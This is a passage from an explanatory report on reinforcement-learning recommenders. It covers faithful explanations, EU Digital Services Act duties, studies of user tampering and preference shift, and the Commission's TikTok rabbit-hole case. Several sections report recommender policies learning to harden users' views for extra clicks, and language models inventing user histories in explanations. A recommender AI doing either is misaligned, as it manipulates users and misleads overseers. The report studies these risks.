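For B, the table might show 6 further cooking clips worth 0.1 each and 0.4 documentaries worth 1.0 each, for a total of 1.0. For A, it might show 1 cooking clip and 0.4 documentaries, for a total of 0.5. Subtracting A's counts from B's gives an understandable explanation: "Showing you this video tends to lead to about five more cooking clips."

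The proof shows that the future can't be recovered from the values alone. A company with good logs could still estimate what users usually do after B, but this can differ from what the system learned to predict, which the table records. In a blackjack test, a poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21, a mistake that only its table of predictions showed.

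Yau and colleagues' other tests involved balancing a pole and driving a simulated taxi. Their guarantee that the table matches the values does not hold for neural networks, although the match was good in practice. A feed has far too many situations for a complete table, so engineers would have to group them, for instance by topic. The group names could mislead in the same way as the names of embedding features.

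*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets a person ask why the agent didn't take an action of their choosing. The system simulates what would have followed that action, compares it with what follows the agent's own choice on a set of learned measures, and mentions only the measures that differ. A "why not this one?" button in a feed could work similarly, though it would need a good model of how the user would respond.

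### Paths through a knowledge graph

Some recommenders produce an explanation as they choose an item. A knowledge graph links films, people, genres and users by named relations. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (2019), an agent learns to follow these links from the user to an item worth recommending. Such methods then use a template to put the chosen path into words, as Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues describe in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (2023). For example, one path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user watched, then to the genre "drama film", and then to *Dark Water*.

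The path records how the agent reached the film, which most explanations can't do. But the agent's steps are all links in the graph within a single recommendation, so the reinforcement learning here doesn't account for later effects on the user. The path therefore explains a connection to the user's past but not why B was chosen over A. It also doesn't show that the connection was necessary, since the agent might have reached *Dark Water* by another route if the user had never watched *Interstellar*.

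People also rate true paths poorly. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had a language model write explanations for film recommendations from a system of this kind. In one version the model received the real path, and in another it received only the film's title and instructions to write for a lay reader and make the system more transparent. Without information about the user, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. On a five-point scale, 216 participants rated the explanations written without real information highest of the five types tested, with an average of 3.63, and those written from the real path lowest, with 3.12.

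This result doesn't mean that people prefer falsehoods. The path explanations were about one sentence long, and longer texts got higher ratings throughout the study. The participants were also rating recommendations made for users in an existing dataset, so they would have found it harder to spot an invented preference than people reading about their own accounts. But a company that chose its explanations by user ratings alone would have chosen the invented ones.

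### Explanations that train the recommender

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), by researchers at Spotify and the University of Cambridge, uses explanations to determine which recommendations the learning algorithm reinforces, rather than showing them to users. It introduces *explanatory world models*, which start from an outcome and identify earlier events that may have caused it. In the paper's version, a language model receives the record of a finished session, picks out earlier events that plausibly contributed to the result, and gives each a weight. Training then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights. For example, if a reward of 4 has two causes with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, they receive 3 and 1.

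One experiment simulated users of a short-video app who left when the tags on videos repeated. The recommender wasn't given this rule. The explanations yielded an approximate version of it, which blocked any video that shared a tag with the previous five. The researchers also tried a stricter version that blocked any video with a tag already used in the session.

| Rule | Videos per session | Reward per video | Total reward |
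|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0.467 | 3.773 |
| No tag from the last five videos | 12.3 | 0.546 | 6.736 |
| No tag from the whole session | 30 | 0.442 | 13.249 |
| The simulator's true rule | 30 | 0.522 | 15.653 |

In each row, session length times reward per video gives the total, apart from rounding. With the strict rule, the total was 3.5 times as high as with no rule. Sessions were 3.7 times as long, and they ended at 30 videos only because the simulation stopped there. The simulated users responded slightly less well to each video, with reward per video falling by 5%, so the whole gain came from longer sessions. The five-video rule increased both session length and reward per video.

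If a real feed used the strict rule, a faithful explanation would be "People tend to leave when we repeat a topic, so we chose a new one." "We thought you'd enjoy some variety" would be plausible but unfaithful. Corcoll and colleagues caution that the gain came from the blocking rule and is not evidence that moving rewards around helps.

It is also unclear how often the language model identifies the real causes. Its explanations helped on MovieLens, where it could read film titles. On short videos with anonymous labels, training on its explanations did worse than training on the reward for each video. The model seems to rely on general knowledge of cause and effect, so its explanations are plausible but not necessarily correct for a given person.

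That matters more in the team's test on a large streaming service, where the reward for a recommendation was the number of later events that the language model linked to it. The test replayed old logs and involved no live users. The new policy picked the logged recommendation 3.75 times as often as a supervised version did. A faithful explanation of such a policy would have to mention that a language model judged which later events a recommendation had caused.

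### Texts that earn a reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write explanations, whose quality then depends on what the reward measures. *Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) trained a small language model to explain book recommendations while leaving the recommender unchanged. A text earns up to 0.5 for length, with the maximum at 40 words, up to 0.3 for containing relevant keywords, and up to 0.2 for complete sentences and punctuation. A text that met all three criteria would get the full score of 1 even if the reason it gave were entirely false. The language model receives the user's reading history and a description of the book, but no information about how the recommender ranked it.

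Tiwari and Chauhan report that recommendations with explanations had a click rate 1.225 times that of recommendations without them. The click rate did not come from people clicking. It came from a formula that added a bonus for how well the explanation matched the user's preferences. The ratio is therefore not evidence that the explanations persuade people, and even persuasion would not show that they are true. The explanations contained invented details about the books in 8% of cases.

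*Curr-RLCER* (Pan and Wei, 2026) rewards a model for writing short texts, for similarity to a reference explanation written by GPT-3.5, and for a tone that matches the rating the user actually gave. The tone reward discourages glowing texts about products the user disliked. But the reference is GPT-3.5's guess at why the item was recommended, so a text can score well on all three criteria without naming anything that affected the recommendation. Training a model to imitate users' reviews has the same weakness and can produce explanations such as "this is a great movie" (*FIRE*, 2025).

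Training could reward explanations for being faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one factor in a language model's input and checking whether its decision changes. The model earns a reward if it mentions a factor that mattered or leaves out one that didn't. A recommender could use the same test on both past evidence and forecasts. For B, engineers would lower the later reward to A's level and run the ranking again. B would drop below A, so an explanation would earn the training reward only if it mentioned later effects. This would require many extra runs of the recommender during training, but it would reward explanations for identifying what affected the ranking.

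### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the *main parameters* of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) explains that the description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters, and make the options easy to reach. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that Article 27 covers how the system works in general, and that the Act has a stricter rule for advertisements. Article 27 therefore doesn't require a platform to explain why a particular person saw a particular video.

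A typical list of signals might include the videos a user watched, how long they watched, what they liked and whom they follow. Two platforms could publish the same list and use the same data, but one could set the discount factor to 0 and the other to 0.9. The first would show A and the second B. The list is accurate for both but doesn't explain the difference, so it seems not to meet the duty to give the most significant criteria.

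The duty to give reasons makes it hard for a company to argue that "parameters" means only inputs and so excludes the reward. *Meaningful XAI* argues that the choice and weighting of parameters must follow human logic, not just correlations found by a machine. In a reward-trained feed, a neural network learns how much weight to give each signal. People at the company make their decisions mostly in the reward, where they decide that later viewing counts, how much it counts and for how long, so the reward is the place to look for any reasons the law requires.

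For some supervised systems, a list can come much closer. X's published code, for example, shows which actions its ranker predicts and which of them count against a post. Together with the weights, this information gives nearly the whole ranking rule. Disclosures are often much vaguer, and *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) cites several legal scholars who argue that a few vague sentences about main parameters hardly amount to transparency.

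Auditors have so far concentrated on users' options. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares EY's audits of three platforms. At YouTube, the auditors changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. At Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that users could find and change the settings. Neither check shows whether the parameters a platform describes are the ones that determine what people see. YouTube's auditors used the right kind of method, though, and the equivalent test for a reward would be to change the discount factor or remove one type of reward and see how many recommendations change.

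A better disclosure can be short. For a system like the one YouTube described in 2019, it could read, "We choose videos partly for how much we expect you to watch over the next several hours. We may show you a video that you are less likely to click if people tend to watch more after it." This contains no uncertain forecast about an individual and reveals little that a competitor could use. Pinterest's rankers would need a similar statement although they are supervised, because they also predict what happens later. A feed like OneRec would need a different disclosure, stating which responses raise its score for the current video and that it limits videos from content farms, which no list of the user's own signals would show.

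## Harm through changed preferences

People may watch more after a particular video for two reasons. The video may lead them to others they already wanted, or it may change their preferences toward something the platform can supply more easily. Both increase the return that the policy is trained to maximise, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened.

Suppose someone who has only watched cooking videos starts clicking on chess. They may have liked chess all along, in which case the recommender has only learned an existing preference. If they came to like chess because the feed kept showing it, that is a *preference shift*. Such shifts can be welcome, since people also discover jazz this way or change their minds after a good argument. *User tampering* is a preference shift that the policy causes as a means to more reward, for example by showing chess because chess fans bring in more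 reward later. *Reward tampering* interferes with the calculation of the reward rather than the viewer's tastes, for example by making an unopened video count as a click.

*Manipulation* is harder to define. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, use the word whenever a user's preferences change during use and the change brings the platform more clicks or purchases, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition makes manipulation easier to measure, but it also covers a feed that accidentally turns a cooking fan into a chess fan. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, studied deliberate manipulation by rewarding simulated recommenders for polarising their users. Sparr does not claim that any platform does this now.

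### A path that runs through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering precisely. In their opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To explain the difference, a model needs a variable for interests that the records don't capture. They call this variable θ, a symbol that here describes the user and not the model's parameters.

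They then draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let A be a recommendation, S the recorded state and R the reward, with subscripts for time. One path from a recommendation to a reward is

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

The system recommends an article, the user's response enters the record, and the response earns a reward. This is what the designers want. But reading can also change a person's interests, which opens another path:

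Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

A recommendation can change a user's interests, which then affect how the user responds to the next recommendation. Training can reward this effect even if nobody designed the system to produce it. REINFORCE, for instance, credits a recommendation with the return that follows it, including any that results from the changed interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system can influence the user's preferences, θ, and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if it has learned to use that influence. The test compares the real policy with the one the same learning process would produce if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies make different recommendations in at least one state, the real policy exploits tampering.

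This test is hard to run outside a simulator, and it needs several training runs in each world because retraining alone can alter recommendations. It also doesn't show whether the change is bad. A music service might play an accessible jazz record first because listeners then come to enjoy more difficult ones. It would have no reason to do so in the imaginary world, so by this definition it exploits tampering.

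The difference from reward tampering matters because most remedies for tampering don't carry over. Several assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't satisfy that assumption, since its records are only useful if they reflect users' interests. Another remedy is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the policy for the engagement that this fixed model predicts. The policy would then gain nothing by changing the user's preferences. But a user who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still be shown very little of it.

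### When tampering pays

A recommender rewarded for total clicks can have an incentive to change a user's views. Suppose a user has a 0.4 chance of clicking an article from their own political side and a 0.1 chance of clicking one from the other side. Thirty articles from their own side bring an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If showing eight opposing articles first hardens the user's views and raises the 0.4 to 0.75, the expected total for thirty articles is 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. These figures are illustrative, including the assumed rise to 0.75.

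Whether showing the eight opposing articles leads to a higher total reward depends on the length of the run and how much the policy discounts later rewards. Over 14 articles, it lowers the total from 5.6 clicks to 5.3. Over thirty articles, it lowers the discounted total from 3.8 to 3.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 per article, but raises it from 6.3 to 7.4 with a factor of 0.95.

The policy doesn't need to plan the whole sequence. If each opposing article contributes an equal share of the rise, showing one loses 0.3 clicks now and adds about 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later article from the user's own side. With 20 of those still to come, the increases add up to nearly 0.9 clicks. Given enough data, an algorithm that credits each recommendation with the clicks that follow it could learn to show opposing articles.

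Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a similar situation, in which a recommender shows a user 30 articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Articles from the opposing side gradually make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the return of each choice in each state by trial and error. It has data on how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked, but not on the user's views.

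| Simulated user | Clicks left | Clicks centre | Clicks right | Main content after the first few articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Right-wing, then left-wing |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Right-wing, then left-wing |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Centrist |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Left-wing, then right-wing |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Left-wing, then right-wing |

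With left-wing users, the policy tested their responses to left-wing and centrist articles for about the first quarter of the run. It showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, then exploited the users' hardened views in the second half by showing mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's views could not harden in this simulation, and the policy showed that user centrist articles. It used the same strategy on four types of user that were absent from training.

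Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into the simulation. They based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The experiment therefore shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. It gives no evidence of how strong the effect is in real people or whether any deployed feed uses it.

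A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because Q-learning repeatedly learned the tampering policy although a safer one was nearly as good. The crude policy also hardens users a little, because about a third of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a harmless policy would earn, though one could take the similar rewards as a hopeful sign that avoiding tampering would reduce rewards only slightly.

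### Shifts without planning

A recommender can change a user's preferences even if it picks each article only for its immediate chance of a click. Suppose a user has a 0.40 chance of clicking on one topic and a 0.38 chance on another, and each article shown raises the chance for its topic by 0.01. A supervised ranker will show the first topic every time. After ten articles the chances are 0.50 and 0.38, and a model retrained on the new data will favour the first topic even more strongly.

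*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this more generally. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. It includes changes in what users want and in who the users are. For example, a news feed full of inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and keep those whose clicks are easier to predict.

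An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's performance. It is *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited data, and *revealed* if it would. Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of which training methods reveal it. In one, a supervised model predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, the model passed by guessing close to zero.

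The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a model and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many models then made bad predictions that made later ones easier, although error was measured the same way as before. Platforms may do something similar when they run several rankers for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Even if each ranker predicted only the next click, this selection would favour any that had changed users in ways that increased engagement. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the same logic.

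Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore future rewards. In one test, one of two actions reduces the current reward by 0.5 and increases the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that counts only the present reward should never choose that action. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero still chose it 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner repeated its actions so often that it credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

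Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They point out that users' interests shift by design in this simulation, because every article raises interest in its topic. They found that population-based training made those interests change faster and further. As a remedy, moving the models between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

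A 2026 simulation of compulsive use also involves no planning by the recommender. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user whose choices come partly from habit and partly from planning. The value of an action is

Q = β × Q(planning) + (1 − β) × Q(habit)

so a user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. The standard recommender gains 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it. Where most content was addictive for a group of users, most of them came to choose short-term rewards at the expense of their well-being. Users who found little of the content addictive gradually left the platform.

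Livella and colleagues then added a second module, which receives a reward of +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. This reduced compulsive use, but many users stopped using the platform altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into a balance between the platform and healthier activities. The simulation assumes that a short session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one, which again accounts for some of the overuse. The harm also differs from a preference shift, because the user's goals may stay the same while habit increasingly overrides them. Measuring only changes in goals would miss it.

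### What supervised models learn from manipulative data

Zhu and colleagues tested whether supervised models learn manipulation from their training logs. Their benchmark, Mirror, first shows a simulated user each item on its own and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities count as the user's initial favourites. The recommender then interacts with the user, and Mirror measures how many items the user clicks and what share of those clicks goes to the initial favourites.

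The *manipulation score* compares a list with one that ranks the same items by initial preference. With C for the click rate and F for the favourites' share of clicks, it is

exp( max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0] )

where F₀ and C₀ belong to the ranking by initial preference. Suppose that ranking gets clicks on 20% of items, with 80% of the clicks on favourites, and another gets 24% and 60%. The two terms are 0.14 and 0.09, so the score is 1.26. A score of 1 means no manipulation.

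Some of the effects this score measures are momentary. In one experiment, users choose between a slow, cheap form of transport and a fast, expensive one. Adding a third option that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one makes the cheap one look better and draws clicks away from the option users would otherwise favour. Economists call this the decoy effect, and it can raise clicks without changing what users want the next day.

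To measure longer-term change, Mirror compares the user's ranked favourites at the start with those after several rounds. The preference shift ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. In one experiment, a neural network trained on records of online games simulated the players. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks, then trained supervised models, including BERT4Rec, only on the data that policy had collected.

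| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by initial preferences | 43.8% | 100.0% | 0.650 |
| Reward-trained policy | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |
| BERT4Rec without the latest clicks | 45.7% | 69.5% | 0.756 |
| BERT4Rec with the latest clicks | 49.5% | 61.1% | 0.769 |

The supervised models had no reward for future clicks, but when most of their training data came from the reward-trained policy, they shifted preferences almost as much as that policy did. Seeing the latest clicks made the models behave more like the policy. When most of the data came from the ranking by initial preferences, the models that saw the latest clicks shifted preferences less than the others did. An auditor who knew only that the current ranker was supervised could therefore miss the influence of an earlier reward-trained system.

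But in the first row, preferences shifted by 0.650 even though the recommender only followed users' initial preferences, so the reward-trained policy added just 0.124. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but their simulated users were neural networks fitted to real people's clicks, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on people.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

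Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new policy would change its users before they deploy it. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences, u. Engineers assume a rule that links preferences to choices, under which the chance of picking item x grows with e^(βx·u). They train the network so that its estimates make the recorded choices likely.
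2. The new policy proposes a set of items. The model simulates the user's choice, adds it to the history and estimates the preferences again. Repeating this step gives a forecast of how the user would change.
3. Engineers compare the forecast with *safe shifts*, which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for safe shifts. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations, which the team treats as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance from a baseline is

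D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new policy and E is the average over simulated choices. It measures how much better those items suit the user's changed preferences than the preferences they would have had under the baseline.

For example, suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and each list contains one item. A policy moves a user's preferences from 130 to 270 degrees and then shows an item at 270 degrees. The item scores 1 on the new preferences, which would be a perfect match if only engagement were measured. It scores −0.77 on the old preferences, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

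To discourage such shifts, the training objective sums ordinary engagement and the items' scores under both baselines, weighting all three equally. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, comparing reward-trained policies with myopic ones, which consider only the next choice.

| Score of the chosen items | Myopic | Reward-trained | Myopic with penalty | Reward-trained with penalty |
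|---|---|---|---|---|
| On current preferences | 5.71 | **7.49** | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| On initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | **6.21** |
| On preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | **4.57** |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | **16.05** |

Without the penalty, the reward-trained policy produced the most engagement, but the items it led users to choose would have had almost no value to them under their initial preferences. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the reward-trained policy had the highest total, as expected, since it was trained on that total. However, its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would readily accept it.

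Those results assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the team trained and evaluated the policies with the learned model instead, its estimates ranked the policies correctly but made the dangerous one look better than it was. The estimated total for this unpenalised policy was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised policy was much closer, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. A company could thus use the model to compare policies, but it shouldn't rely on the model to measure how bad the worst one is.

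Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would act on an incentive to change users. The simulated users' choices were more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a policy could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property, and that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take far more data to model.

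### Which changes are legitimate?

The hardest problem is choosing what to compare a changed user with. Each baseline that researchers have tried goes wrong somewhere.

| Baseline | Where it appears | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | Carroll and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Counts learning and growing up as departures |
| Preferences after a random feed | Carroll and colleagues | Depends on what the catalogue happens to contain |
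| A world where recommendations don't change preferences | Kasirzadeh and Evans | Treats a helpful introduction to jazz as tampering |

If most of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, the random feed will be mostly gossip too, so it isn't neutral. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see and consider everything on offer, but nobody can do that. They therefore treat a large distance from a baseline as a reason to investigate further, and accept that the penalty will sometimes rule out harmless policies.

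Krueger and colleagues suggest that removing the incentive to change preferences is often better than creating an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to respond to good arguments and evidence. Removing the incentive also avoids having to define the right preferences, but it offers less protection against supervised feedback loops, where preferences can change without any such incentive. A platform might reasonably remove the incentive and still measure preference shifts, without automatically penalising all of them.

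### Evidence from real users

Experiments on people have given mixed results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they detected no polarising effect on attitudes in the short term. This is good evidence that one session of partisan videos does not radicalise most viewers. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of use.

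*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

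Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The University of St.Gallen explains that people kept following accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence, so it is a poor baseline for anyone who has used the algorithm before. This lingering influence may also help explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little change when they switched the algorithm off. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments couldn't rule out an effect from earlier exposure.

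The X experiment is the strongest evidence here that a real feed can change what people think. It changed opinions on current issues but not which party people identified with. It doesn't show user tampering, which would require that X's algorithm picked posts because changed opinions bring more engagement later. The experiment didn't vary how far ahead the system counted rewards, and an ordinary supervised ranker could have had the same effect.

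A field experiment in China shows how a supervised system can turn a brief change in the feed into a lasting one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week in 2022 when a large short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped doing so for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

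Late-night use *rose* by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The clips produced new data, and the system updated its estimates of these users' interests and then showed them more related videos. The ranker they describe weights predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, so this loop doesn't require a policy that plans ahead.

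The size of the effect calls for some caution. About 18% of the treated group saw a sleep reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, people who saw one because of the campaign gained, on average, about six times as many hours as the treated group as a whole. That is a large gain from a clip of less than thirty seconds, even with the feed's later changes.

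Luo and colleagues interpret the result as the discovery of existing tastes, which would be ordinary learning and not a preference shift. But weeks of extra celebrity videos could also have created the taste. Clicks on celebrities would rise in either case, so clicks alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Asking people about their interests before and after such a campaign would help. It would also help to ask whether they were glad of the extra hours they spent watching, since a recommender can discover a real taste for late-night videos in someone who would rather be asleep.

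## Repeated exposure as harm: the European Commission's case against TikTok

A feed can harm people without changing what they want. Someone who already worries about their weight may keep watching diet videos, and the feed may keep supplying them, though a moderator would have no reason to remove any single video. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to such runs of videos, which it calls "rabbit holes". It is especially concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation and body image.

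*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. The videos included trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", and an official described them as the "least harmful" category on the platform.

### What checking single videos misses

Moderation misses the harm caused by a sequence of videos because a moderator judges each video by itself, regardless of how many similar videos the viewer has seen that day. Adding up the harm of each video doesn't solve the problem, because the total harm for forty diet videos is the same whether someone sees them in one evening or over a year.

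Removing videos that break a platform's rules can do little to reduce the share of sad videos a user sees. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. He had viewed more than 7,500 videos in two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke TikTok's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. If TikTok had removed every video in that 10%, between 70% and 81% of the remaining videos would still have had sad themes, depending on how far the two groups overlapped. The review can't establish what part the videos played in his death.

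### Four measures of a run

To measure a run, an auditor first decides which videos belong to a theme, such as dieting. Four simple measures then describe different features of the run:

- *Theme share* is the fraction of the next 50 videos, or some other fixed number, that belong to the theme.
- *Longest streak* is the largest number of videos on the theme in a row.
- *Persistence* is the theme share after the user taps "not interested", divided by the share before. A value of 1 means that the tap changed nothing.
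- *Fade time* is the number of videos after the tap before the theme stays away for a set stretch, here five videos.

The two feeds below are invented, and each has 20 videos. Each filled circle is a diet video, and the bar marks a tap on "not interested".

Scattered: ● ○ ● ○ ○ ● ○ ● ○ ○ | ● ○ ● ○ ○ ● ○ ● ○ ○

Clustered: ○ ○ ○ ○ ● ● ● ● ● ● | ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○

| Measure | Scattered feed | Clustered feed |
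|---|---|---|
| Theme share | 40% | 40% |
| Longest streak | 1 | 8 |
| Persistence | 40% ÷ 40% = 1.00 | 20% ÷ 60% = 0.33 |
| Fade time | More than 10 videos | 2 videos |

The clustered feed has a much longer streak, but its user gets away from the theme two videos after asking to. In the scattered feed, no two diet videos are adjacent, but the button has no effect. The scattered feed would pass a rule against showing similar videos back to back. These measures can't determine which feed is worse for someone with an eating disorder, because that is a medical question.

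Auditors also need to compare long streaks with what chance would produce. If each of 20 videos had an independent 40% chance of being about dieting, a streak of eight or more dieting videos would occur only about 0.5% of the time. But if 73% of 7,500 videos are sad, the longest streak of sad videos would be roughly 25 even in random order. At that level, the main problem is the share of sad videos, and reordering the feed would help little.

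The results also depend on how broadly the auditor defines the theme. A diet video and a gym video may fall into different clusters of a platform's embeddings, even though a viewer experiences both as videos about having the wrong body. A platform that alternated between the two clusters could report a varied feed.

### The findings of November 2026

The case rests on two articles of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

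The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok breached both, by not adequately assessing how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes and by using countermeasures that don't work well enough. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear. The Commission also said that tapping "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something. Officials told Martin and other journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

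A simple scoring rule can produce this behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed scores each video by its predicted watch time in seconds, minus 50 times the predicted chance that the user taps "not interested". The predicted watch time is 40 seconds for a diet video and 20 for a football video, and the predicted chance of a tap is 2% for both, so they score 39 and 19. The user then taps "not interested" on a diet video, and the model raises its estimate for the next one to 20%. That video still scores 30. The estimate would have to exceed 42% for the football video to rank higher. Even if the tap raised it that far, the estimate could fall again as the user watched more videos, and the diet videos would return.

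The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

How much the Commission has to prove is likely to be disputed. In a client briefing on earlier findings against TikTok, the law firm Slaughter and May asked what the Commission must show before it can make a platform change its design. Articles 34 and 35 seem to call for different evidence. Under Article 34, it may be enough to show that TikTok never properly examined the sequences its feed produces, even if nobody can prove that those sequences made anyone ill. Under Article 35, the Commission needs evidence about what people see after TikTok's measures have taken effect.

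The Commission has published little of its evidence. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging the results. For measures of runs, the number of accounts matters more than the number of videos, and 20,000 videos could come from forty accounts with 500 each or two with 10,000 each.

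### Earlier findings and the state of the case

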